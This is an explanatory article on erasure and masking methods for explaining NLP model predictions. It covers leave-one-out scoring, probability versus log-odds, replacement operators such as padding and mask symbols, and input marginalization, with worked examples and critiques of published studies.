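# Erasure and masking explanations in NLP, and the case for perturbing text below the token

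## What it means to explain a prediction by removing part of the input

An erasure explanation is meant to identify which parts of a text mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Someone removes or covers one part of the text, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The size of the change counts as evidence of how much that part mattered. The older name, occlusion, comes from image recognition, where researchers covered patches of a picture. In natural language processing (NLP), researchers have applied the procedure to classifiers that label a film review as positive or negative, and later to language models that write text. The explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one output for one text and does not describe how the model behaves in general.

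*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that remove parts of an input, and linked all of them to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which is much older than computers. Mill's method compares two cases that agree in every circumstance but one, and attributes any difference in the outcome to that circumstance. The conclusion is reliable only if the cases really do differ in just one circumstance, which is hard to ensure with text.

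### Scoring one word at a time

We can treat the model as a function f that takes a text x and returns the probability of one particular output. The output might be the label "negative" for a review classifier, or a particular next word for a language model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the language model case. Computing the explanation requires only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), gradients or internal activations.

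The person then chooses a unit, the piece of text to remove as a whole. It can be a character, a word, a phrase or a sentence. The number that an explanation attaches to a unit is its attribution score, and the simplest rule for computing one is leave-one-out:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Suppose a classifier receives the sentence "The film was not good" and returns a probability of 0.92 for "negative". Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.15, while removing "film" lowers it only to 0.91.

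| Text the model receives | Probability of "negative" | Score of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.92 | – |
| The film was good | 0.15 | 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77 |
| The was not good | 0.91 | 0.92 − 0.91 = 0.01 |

By these numbers, the prediction depended mostly on "not" and hardly at all on "film". Scoring all five words takes six runs of the model, one on the full sentence and one with each word removed. A score is negative when removing the unit raises the probability of the output.

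With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, the score of "not" for "positive" has to be −0.77, because whatever one label loses the other gains. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, considers it desirable for a word's scores to add up to zero over all the labels, and calls this property Class Zero-Sum. Nothing in leave-one-out makes the scores of the five words add up to 0.92, so they are not shares of the prediction. A score of zero also does not prove that the model ignored a word. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", either may be enough to keep the probability where it was, and only removing them together would show that.

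### Probability or log-odds

Some researchers measure the change in log-odds instead. The odds of an output with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and the score becomes

score(i) = log₂ odds(x) − log₂ odds(x without i)

For "not" this gives 3.52 − (−2.50) = 6.03 (the terms shown are rounded), and for "film" it gives 3.52 − 3.34 = 0.19. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) use this measure in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* and call it "weight of evidence".

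One reason to prefer log-odds is that probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.990, the fall is only 0.009, but the combined probability of all other answers grows tenfold. A fall from 0.550 to 0.541 is the same size but hardly matters. In base-2 log-odds, the two falls are about 3.3 and 0.05.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, gives another reason to use log-odds. Its log-odds are a sum with one weight for each feature present, so removing a feature changes them by exactly its weight, whatever else is in the input. The change in probability, by contrast, depends on how confident the model already was. Neural networks are not sums of this kind, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so when a model is almost certain, tiny changes in its probability can produce very large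 scores.

Leave-one-out ranks the words of a single text in the same order whether scores are measured in probability or log-odds, because all the scores start from the same f(x) and log-odds rise whenever probability rises. The scale matters when averaging scores over many texts, or when comparing a score from a confident prediction with one from an uncertain prediction.

### Words and tokens

The example removed whole words, but most language models take tokens as input. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model receives one symbol for each. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) give the example of "ailments", which subword tokenization cuts into "ai", "lm" and "ents". Cutting words into pieces lets a model cover the language with a limited stock of symbols; BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, has somewhat more than 30,000.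 Many common words have their own token, though smaller tokens can often spell them too. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which can be one token or "ta" plus "ble". Each model has its own tokenizer, so the same sentence can be cut differently for different models. "Token" used to mean a word-like unit set off by spaces and punctuation, but according to *Between words and characters* (2021) it now usually means these smaller pieces, which need not match any linguistic division. Leave-one-out over tokens therefore gives "ailments" three scores, which have to be combined into one score for the word. Zafar and colleagues averaged the scores of a word's pieces before showing them to readers. Adding them up, which is also common, would have made this word look three times as important.

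### From a grey square to a missing word

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed the basic measurement in 2008, for classifiers in general. It compares the prediction when the model has a feature's value with the prediction when that value is unknown. But most models are functions of a complete set of features, as Covert and colleagues point out, so you can't simply leave one out. A model that predicts disease from a patient's age and blood pressure, for example, can't run without a value for age. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore averaged the predictions over other values the feature could take.

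The name "occlusion" comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Plotting the probability of the correct label against the square's position gives a heat map, with low values where the covered region mattered.

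Zeiler and Fergus's first example is a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". They also tracked the most strongly active feature map in a late layer of the network. A feature map is a grid of values that records where in the image one learned pattern appears. In a picture of a car, the most active map responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Covering parts of the picture therefore showed that the strongest internal signal did not correspond to the part that most affected the output.

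Grey is a choice even in images, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant from 2014 that fills the square with random pixel values instead. A grey patch leaves the image the same size and everything outside the patch in place. Text has no equivalent, because no English word means "no information here", and deleting a word shortens the text and pulls its neighbours together.

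In the invented example, removing "not" leaves "The film was good", which is ordinary English with the opposite meaning. Removing "film" leaves "The was not good", which is ungrammatical. The score of 0.77 for "not" therefore comes from comparing two natural sentences, and the score of 0.01 for "film" from comparing a natural sentence with a broken one, but the formula treats both comparisons alike. Harbecke worries that a model may treat the broken grammar itself as evidence for or against a label. That would undermine explanations of a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical, since deleting almost any word could change its answer. Replacing the deleted word with a symbol for "unknown word" keeps the sentence the same length, but Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, note that this can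 also produce ungrammatical input.

Kim and colleagues show how much this can matter with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gave its prediction a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding symbol, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, the probability fell to 0.890, which lowered the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1. They attribute the drop to the altered input being unlike the training data, which tends to make neural networks less confident. Replacing the comma with the word "a" also removed it, but the probability was 0.977, which supports their explanation. The score of a removed word therefore depends partly on what replaces it.

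### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods are another way to assign scores to words. A neural network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and these methods calculate how fast the output would change if those numbers shifted by a tiny amount. This requires access to the inside of the model. It also measures something different from erasure, because no one can change a word by a tiny amount. Harbecke argues that the possible texts are isolated points in the space of vectors, so a small step away from one of them reaches a vector that corresponds to no text. The objection is weaker for images, since a slightly altered picture is still a picture. Harbecke allows that a model's behaviour close to a point may indicate its behaviour further away if the function is smooth enough, but this would have to be checked for each model.

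Attention weights are another candidate for explaining a prediction. They are numbers inside a transformer, the usual design of current language models, and they set how much the calculation at one position draws on each of the others. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw attention weights unfaithful as explanations, so a large weight is not reliable evidence of importance. Erasure has the advantage of testing what happens when the input changes, but it requires extra runs of the model and can produce inputs that look nothing like normal text.

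### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful but implausible. In the invented example, a high score for "not" is plausible because a human reader would also point to that word. Had "film" received 0.77 instead, the explanation would look wrong, but it could still be faithful if the model had mistakenly learned to rely on "film", and finding such mistakes is a large part of why people want explanations.

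Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that seems sensible but does not reflect how the model made the prediction. The judge would be better off with a visibly bad explanation.

People therefore cannot test faithfulness by judging which explanations seem right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but by design the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

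Readers can also misunderstand an explanation whose scores are perfectly faithful. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with the words coloured by randomly drawn scores. The participants rated how important a given word had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings followed the colours, but irrelevant features such as word length also affected them. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

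The leave-one-out score of 0.77 is an exact measure of the fall in probability between two outputs of the invented model. Faithfulness comes into question when someone concludes from that fall that the model relied on "not" to the same degree. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps over text assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. "Not good" clearly violates it, since "not" matters in that sentence largely because "good" comes after it. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, and propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

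## The first erasure studies of language models

In 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky at Stanford used erasure to find out what neural networks depended on when they labelled text. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, they erased words and groups of words, as well as single numbers in the word vectors and single units in the hidden layers. They wanted to explain the networks' decisions and find the parts of an input that led to mistakes.

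### A score based on relative change

Li and colleagues score a word by its effect on the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For a single text, their Equation 1 as printed amounts to

importance = (loss before erasure − loss after erasure) / loss before erasure

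and they average the result over the test examples that contain the word.

The printed equation gives the opposite sign to the paper's tables. Erasing a helpful word raises the loss, so the equation makes its score negative, but the tables give helpful words positive scores. A slip in the sign of the logarithm wouldn't explain this, because the loss appears both above and below the line and the sign cancels. The tables fit this version instead:

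importance = (loss after erasure − loss before erasure) / loss before erasure

The loss can't fall below 0, so this score can't fall below −1, and it has no upper limit. The word scores in the tables range from −0.93 to 104, but the printed equation can't produce a score above 1.

In the invented example "The film was not good", erasing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.92 to 0.15. If "negative" is the correct label, the loss rises from 0.083 to 1.897 (using natural logarithms, though the base does not affect the score). The score of "not" is then about 22, although the equation as printed would give −22. Erasing "film" lowers the probability only to 0.91, for a score of 0.13.

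A score of s means that erasure multiplied the loss by 1 + s or, equivalently, raised the original probability to the power 1 + s. Readers can therefore easily work out which changes in probability a published score could represent.

### Three sentiment classifiers

Li and colleagues compared three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. All three were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a vector that represents the words so far. The plain version (RNN) labelled whole sentences with an accuracy of 0.453. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which adds gates that control what the vector keeps and discards, reached 0.501. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions, reached 0.526.

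| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The scores mostly fall from left to right, as the accuracies do, though "hated" and "love" are partial exceptions. Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words and the plain RNN the least. They suggest that the gates help LSTMs focus on such words.

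The scores don't establish this, because the ratio is also larger when the model starts out confident. For a single sentence, a score of 104 could mean that the probability of the correct label fell from 0.999 to 0.900, and a score of 3.3 could mean a fall from 0.50 to 0.05, which most people would call the larger effect. A model that starts at 0.50 could hardly score 104, since the probability would have to fall to about 2 in 10³².

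Measuring the change in log-odds removes part of the problem. Suppose that erasing a word divides the odds of the correct label by 11 in two models, so that the change in log-odds is the same. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90 in one model, the score is 9.5. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.12 in the other, the score is only 3.2, even though the fall in probability is about five times as large. More accurate models often give the correct label a higher probability, so the bidirectional LSTM might have received higher scores even if erasure had shifted the log-odds equally in all three networks. Li and colleagues don't report the probabilities before erasure, so readers can't tell whether the higher scores reflect larger shifts in log-odds or just higher initial probabilities.

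None of this affects the ranking of words within one sentence, and neither does the choice between probability and log-odds. But Li and colleagues average a word's scores over many sentences, and a few sentences on which the model was nearly certain can dominate the average.

Later work gives another reason not to compare models this way. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested two transformer classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, by replacing words with an unknown-word symbol, most important first, until the prediction changed. On a set of Wikipedia comments, the two models were almost equally good at detecting toxic language, scoring 90.3 and 90.7 on a standard measure of accuracy. But BERT's prediction never changed for 9% of the texts, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. Crothers and colleagues conclude that measures of this kind can compare explanations of one model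 but not the interpretability of different models.

In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) criticized Li and colleagues for relying on anecdotal evidence and tried a numerical check. They compared an LSTM's word scores with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same film reviews. Leave-one-out scores correlated with those weights at 0.51 at most, compared with 0.72 for a gradient method and 0.76 for their own method, which splits the LSTM's internal calculation into parts. On Yelp reviews, the differences were smaller, and their method reached only 0.52.

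This is weak evidence against leave-one-out. Logistic regression gives a word the same weight in every sentence, while a word's effect in an LSTM can depend on its neighbours. Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", where leave-one-out and other existing methods score "favorite" as negative or neutral. They count this as a failure because the word is positive by itself. But the phrase is negative partly because it contains "favorite", so a negative score could accurately describe the word's effect there.

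### Erasing dimensions and retraining

Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of word vectors before they erased whole words. They used two sets of pretrained vectors, word2vec and GloVe, that each represented a word with 50 numbers. They trained small networks on these vectors for eight tasks, including identifying parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how common a word is. To erase a dimension, they set its value to 0 and ran the trained network again.

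Several word2vec dimensions mattered, and different tasks relied on different ones, but a single GloVe dimension, number 31, dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed dimension 31 and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both and retrained.

The accuracies hardly moved. In these figures a lower error is better for word frequency, and a higher accuracy is better for the other tasks:

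| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Names | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Sentiment of single words | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Word frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

Li and colleagues' claim that performance does not drop holds for the tasks scored by accuracy when both dimensions are removed, but the error in predicting word frequency rose by 18%. Removing only dimension 31 lowered sentiment accuracy by about 17 of 446 test words. That drop disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed, so it may be due to chance.

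The exception fits their explanation that both dimensions carry information about word frequency. Frequency accounts for 55% of the variation in the size of dimension 31 and 27% for dimension 26. Word2vec has no such dimensions, presumably because its training procedure skips many occurrences of common words.

Dimension 31's high score was correct, since the original network did depend on it. But the score didn't show that other dimensions held enough of the same information for a retrained network to do without it. Dimension 26's lower score didn't mean that it held little useful information, either. Erasing one of several redundant parts therefore reveals little about what information is available, as when a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful".

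The hidden layers showed a similar pattern, with importance lower and more evenly spread across the units in higher layers. Li and colleagues infer that the final decision is more robust to a change in any one unit. Even if every unit scores low, the layer as a whole may still be indispensable.

Dimensions related to frequency also exist in much larger models. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports a correlation between how often a token occurs in the training text and the size of unusually large values inside transformers. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) identified last-layer dimensions that have extreme values on most inputs and set them to 0. In Pythia-12b, erasing 36 of 5,120 dimensions cut the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while erasing 36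 random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 points. The erasure also raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116, because the erased dimensions had favoured common ones such as "the".

But two of the eight models, OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, lost less than half a point of accuracy. Macocco and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their figures measure how much the existing networks use these dimensions, not whether new networks could perform well without them.

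### Words that make the prediction worse

Some words in Li and colleagues' sentiment study have negative scores, meaning that erasing them raised the probability the model gave the correct label. Li and colleagues use these words to analyze the model's errors. For example, "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is a very positive review, and "bonehead" has a score of −0.82 in the bidirectional LSTM. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.05, erasing "bonehead" would have raised it to 0.58.

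The sign of a word's score depends on which label it is computed for. Li and colleagues always use the correct label, so they need labelled data. If the model had wrongly classified the review as negative, "bonehead" would have a negative score for the correct label and probably a positive one for the predicted label. An explanation of the prediction would list the word as a reason for it.

They sort the errors into four patterns:

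- The word describes something in the film rather than the reviewer's opinion. In one positive review the film "evokes shame" among its characters.
- The context reverses the word's usual sentiment, as with "smartest bonehead".
- The word belongs to something hoped for or meant ironically, as in "i should be enjoying this".
- The sentence concedes a point before or after its main judgement. A review that calls a film flat still praises one "revelatory" performance.

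These patterns are useful for improving the classifier, because each suggests a kind of sentence that the training data should contain. But not every entry in the tables fits them. The word "captivating" has a score of −0.76 in a review that calls a film a captivating comedy of manners. The correct label there is "positive", not "very positive", so the model may have correctly treated the word as praise but rated the review too highly. Another entry, with a neutral label, consists only of the text "brimful.", so erasing the word leaves just a full stop. The prediction probably improved only because the network happened to classify an almost empty text as "neutral", which is no evidence of how it interprets "brimful".

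Erasing a word can also improve the accuracy of current language models that write out their reasoning. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed each word of a prompt in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the model's response changed. Starting with the most influential word, they asked the same model whether the response depended on it. For the first word that received a "no", they set the model's stored vectors to zero and generated a new response. Across four models and five sets of problems, this raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points.

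Unlike negative importance, the procedure does not require correct labels. But Jiang and colleagues measure only the size of a word's influence, not whether removing the word makes the response more or less likely, so this measure alone was not enough to find harmful words. The most influential words were often numbers needed for the calculation, so suppressing the most influential word without asking the extra question worked less well.

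### The fewest words that change the decision

A score for every word does not show which words were enough to decide the outcome. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost had already proposed a different kind of explanation, a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. The set must be minimal, so removing only some of its words would leave the class unchanged. In one of their examples, a classifier had marked a web page as adult content. The explanation included "welcome" alongside more obvious words, because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

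Martens and Provost's search removes each word alone and records the change in the classifier's score. It then takes the removal that moved the score furthest towards another class, tries removing each remaining word along with it, and repeats this until the class changes. They prove that, for a linear classifier that uses only the presence or absence of each word, the search changes the class by removing as few words as possible. Their classifiers ignored word order, so removing a word could not break the grammar of the input.

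Li and colleagues wanted the smallest such set for neural networks that do read words in order. A text of 120 words has 2¹²⁰ subsets, too many to try. They instead trained a second network by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. This network marks each word in a text to be kept or removed. If the label changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of removed words, so it is 0.5 for removing two words and 0.1 for removing ten. Otherwise, the reward is 0. A penalty for switching back and forth between keeping and removing within a sentence favors the removal of whole phrases. The classifier under study stays fixed throughout.

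To test this, they collected about 870,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests had rated aspects such as service, location, rooms and value from 1 to 5. A guest's ratings of different aspects tend to rise and fall together, which could confuse a classifier. So for each aspect they picked the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others. They used two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences.

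In the four sample reviews Li and colleagues print, the search found phrases about the relevant aspect. It had to remove more words to change the LSTM's decision than the memory network's, and with the LSTM it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. The memory network was more accurate (39.4% against 29.8% for rooms, for example), but a simple classifier based on pairs of words reached 41.1%.

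Neater sets of erased words are not necessarily more faithful, though. If the LSTM's prediction for the rooms did depend partly on what a guest wrote about the location, a set that includes those words describes the model correctly. The extra words could also be there because the search failed to find a smaller set, and Li and colleagues do not compare its results with the true minimum.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compared approximate methods with exact answers on the related problem of finding the fewest words that preserve a prediction. They used a small sentiment classifier, for which they could find the exact answer by trying every combination of words. A search based on reinforcement learning found the best set for only 8.8% of sentences, and their own method found it for 32.7%. Their version of reinforcement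 learning differed from Li and colleagues', so the 8.8% figure does not apply directly to the latter, but it suggests that a set found this way is often not the smallest.

Even a perfect search for the smallest sufficient input can leave out tokens that the model used. De Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest input that preserves a "yes" is a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right on almost every test. Searching for the fewest digits whose removal changes the decision has the same problem. With five 8s and three 1s, removing any two 8s changes the correct answer to "no", so ten different pairs qualify, and none includes all the digits that the network counted.

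Some predictions can't be changed by removing words. Martens and Provost explain why a page belongs to a class of interest, such as adult content, but not why it belongs to the default class, because an ordinary page may contain no words whose removal would change its classification. This probably accounts for part of what Crothers and colleagues found, since about 91% of their Wikipedia comments were not toxic.

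A small change in probability can be enough to change the most likely next word. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%. "Significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the most likely word, mainly because the two probabilities had been close to begin with.

### The omission score

All these measures need an output to watch, such as a label or a next word. The omission score looks at the network's internal representation of the whole sentence instead. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it as

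omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without word i))

where h(S) is the network's hidden vector at the end of sentence S. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so the score is 0 if removing the word leaves the direction unchanged. The score was already in a 2016 preprint by Kádár and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite.

Kádár and colleagues used erasure to compare two recurrent networks that shared the same word vectors and learned from the same image captions. One predicted a numerical description of the picture, and the other the next word. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the picture network had high scores for "baby" and "bed". With the full caption, its closest match among the stored pictures was a baby on a bed with a laptop. When "baby" was removed, the closest match was a man lying on a bed.

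Over thousands of captions, the picture network was sensitive mostly to nouns, while the next-word network's scores were more evenly spread. Kádár and colleagues say that results this close to what they expected help validate the method, but the results alone show only that the scores are plausible.

A comparison with a simpler network is better evidence. The simpler network added up the word vectors of a caption, so word order could not affect its result. Kádár and colleagues tested how well they could predict omission scores from the word alone, and then from the word and its position. For the simpler network, adding position raised the share of variation explained only from 65% to 66%. A rise this small is expected if the scores reflect how the network works. For the next-word network, the share rose from 36% to 70%.

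That rise also reveals a limitation. A network that predicts the next word depends heavily on recent words, and the omission score is measured only at the end of the sentence, so an early word can score low even if it was essential for predicting the word after it. The score also can't distinguish a word that supports an output from one that counts against it. And because it requires the hidden vector, someone who can see only a model's outputs can't compute it.

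## What takes the place of a removed word

The leave-one-out formula contains the term f(x without i), but a model can't run on a text with a gap in it. Whoever computes the score has to choose a replacement operator, which is the rule for what the model receives instead. Each operator defines "without" differently, so the same word in the same sentence can have several correctly calculated scores that measure different things. The table applies the main operators to "not" in "The film was not good".

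| Operator | What the model receives in place of "not" | Question the score answers | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, so "was" and "good" become neighbours | What if the writer had left the word out? | Plain text |
| Zero vector | A list of zeros | What if the word's vector held no values? | Internals |
| Padding symbol | Filler | What if there were only filler here? | Token input |
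| Unknown-word symbol | A sign for any word outside the vocabulary | What if the model didn't know this word? | Token input |
| Mask symbol | A sign for a hidden word | What if the model couldn't see this word? | Token input |
| Blocked attention | The word itself, which no other position can use | What if the rest of the calculation had to do without it? | Internals |
| Sampled substitutes | "very", "really" and other likely words | What if a different likely word stood here? | Plain text and a second model |

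Deleting a word or substituting another works on any model that accepts text. Replacing it with a special symbol requires control over the model's input tokens, because a service that accepts only text may treat the symbol's written name as ordinary characters.

Deletion is the simplest operator, but it affects more than the removed word. Every later word shifts one position earlier, and the tokenizer may split the new text differently. Broken grammar can also distort the scores in one direction. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Many words of "It's a masterpiece." would then look important, while the words of a negative review would look unimportant.

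Real classifiers stay fairly accurate when a single token is deleted. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token per text in three datasets, and the accuracy of their BERT classifiers fell by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. But accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. A replacement can distort a score without changing the label, as padding did when it replaced the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun."

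### Symbols that are supposed to mean nothing

Kim and colleagues call padding "zero erasure" because the padding symbol is token zero in BERT's vocabulary. They also tested the unknown-word symbol, but not the mask symbol. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the mask symbol during pretraining, but the symbol never appears in the data used to fine-tune the classifiers. Whether a symbol can stand for a missing word therefore depends on how the model was trained.

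Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, without a mask symbol, and researchers disagree about whether one can still serve as a neutral replacement. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, used masking to study how small changes in a prompt's formatting affected 50 open models. To remove "green" from "He is a green hand", they replaced it with a mask symbol. They claim this cancels the word's meaning while keeping the input similar to the training data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in almost the same words, and neither passage supports it with a measurement.

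The symbols that Qin and colleagues inserted make the claim harder to accept. For Llama 2 and Mistral they used the unknown-word token, for Llama 3 a padding token, and for two sizes of Qwen3 the token that pads visual input. For many other Qwen models they used a token that also marks the end of a text, and so has a meaning of its own. Because the symbol varied between models, differences between model families may partly be due to the symbols.

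*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that next-token models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information. The paper's model is a diffusion language model, which trains by filling in masked tokens at every position, so it learns that the mask symbol means a position carries no information.

In a small test on 100 film-review examples with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with the unknown-word symbol or padding. They counted how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping an equal number of random tokens. An explanation no better than chance would win about half of these comparisons. Explanations from attention weights won 59.8% with deletion, but 12.9% with the unknown-word symbol and 13.4%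 with padding.

If the symbols had only added noise, the rate should have moved towards 50%. A rate near 13% suggests that they pushed GPT-2's output in a systematic direction, which neutral symbols shouldn't do. Basu and Chakraborty describe the masked outputs as degenerate and don't use masking for generative models. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a result from one old model can't show whether the symbols are neutral for the 50 models that Qin and colleagues studied.

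Other recent work still uses such symbols. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring the prompt tokens of reasoning models, represents a missing token with the vector of the end-of-sequence token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding when it tests explanations of models that process images and text.

With closed models, researchers have to use ordinary text. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) studied how GPT-4o and other models infer personality from people's writing, and replaced the words they wanted to hide with an underscore. They rejected deletion because it brings unrelated words together, and unrelated substitute words because these have their own associations. They acknowledge that removing so much of a text may make it unlike the training data. An underscore also carries meaning, since people use it to mark a blank for the reader to fill in.

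### Blocking attention

Someone who can modify a transformer's computation can leave the word in the text and stop other positions from attending to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this by altering the attention mask, which controls which positions can attend to which others. All tokens keep their positions, and the text does not need to be tokenized again.

Blocking a word removes it more thoroughly if the block begins before the model processes the prompt. Otherwise, positions after the word may already hold information from it, and that information can still affect the answer.

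### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid artificial input altogether. Their method, input marginalization, has BERT estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is at the chosen position, given the rest of the sentence. The classifier runs on the sentence with each of these tokens in turn, and a weighted average of its outputs stands for the prediction without the word:

f(x without i) = Σ p(w | rest of x) × f(x with w at position i)

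The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary, including the original. The score is the log₂-odds of f(x) minus the log₂-odds of this average.

Suppose BERT considers only four words possible in "The film was ___ good":

| Word in the gap | Likelihood | Probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| really | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| not | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.092 |
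| pretty | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.155 |

The average of 0.155 is almost the same as the 0.15 from deletion, so the score of "not" hardly changes (5.97 in log-odds, compared with 6.03). Substitution has a clearer advantage with "film". Deleting it left "The was not good", whereas replacing it with words such as "movie" or "food" would allow a comparison between grammatical sentences.

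The full calculation takes 30,522 runs of the classifier for each word, one for every token in BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens with a likelihood above 0.00001 and divide the sum by their total likelihood. This leaves 791 candidates on average, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A 20-word sentence still takes about 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

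A threshold of 0.001 leaves only 33 candidates on average and gives a correlation of 0.9928. Always taking the 100 most likely tokens gives a lower correlation (0.9823), presumably because some positions allow only a few words and others allow many.

In the comma example, padding lowered the log₂-odds of the prediction from 5.54 to 3.02, so zero erasure gives the comma a score of about 2.5. Input marginalization averages over possible replacements, weighted by their likelihood, including "a" at 0.009 and "not" at 0.002. The word "a" hardly changes the classifier's confidence. "Not" cuts it from 0.979 to 0.457, but has so little weight that the two words together lower the average by only about 0.001. Unless other candidates lower the average much more, the comma's score will be close to zero.

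Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 from input marginalization and 0.175 from zero erasure. Kim and colleagues hoped for this result, but a word that people consider neutral may still influence a classifier, so the result partly reflects how plausible the explanations seem to people.

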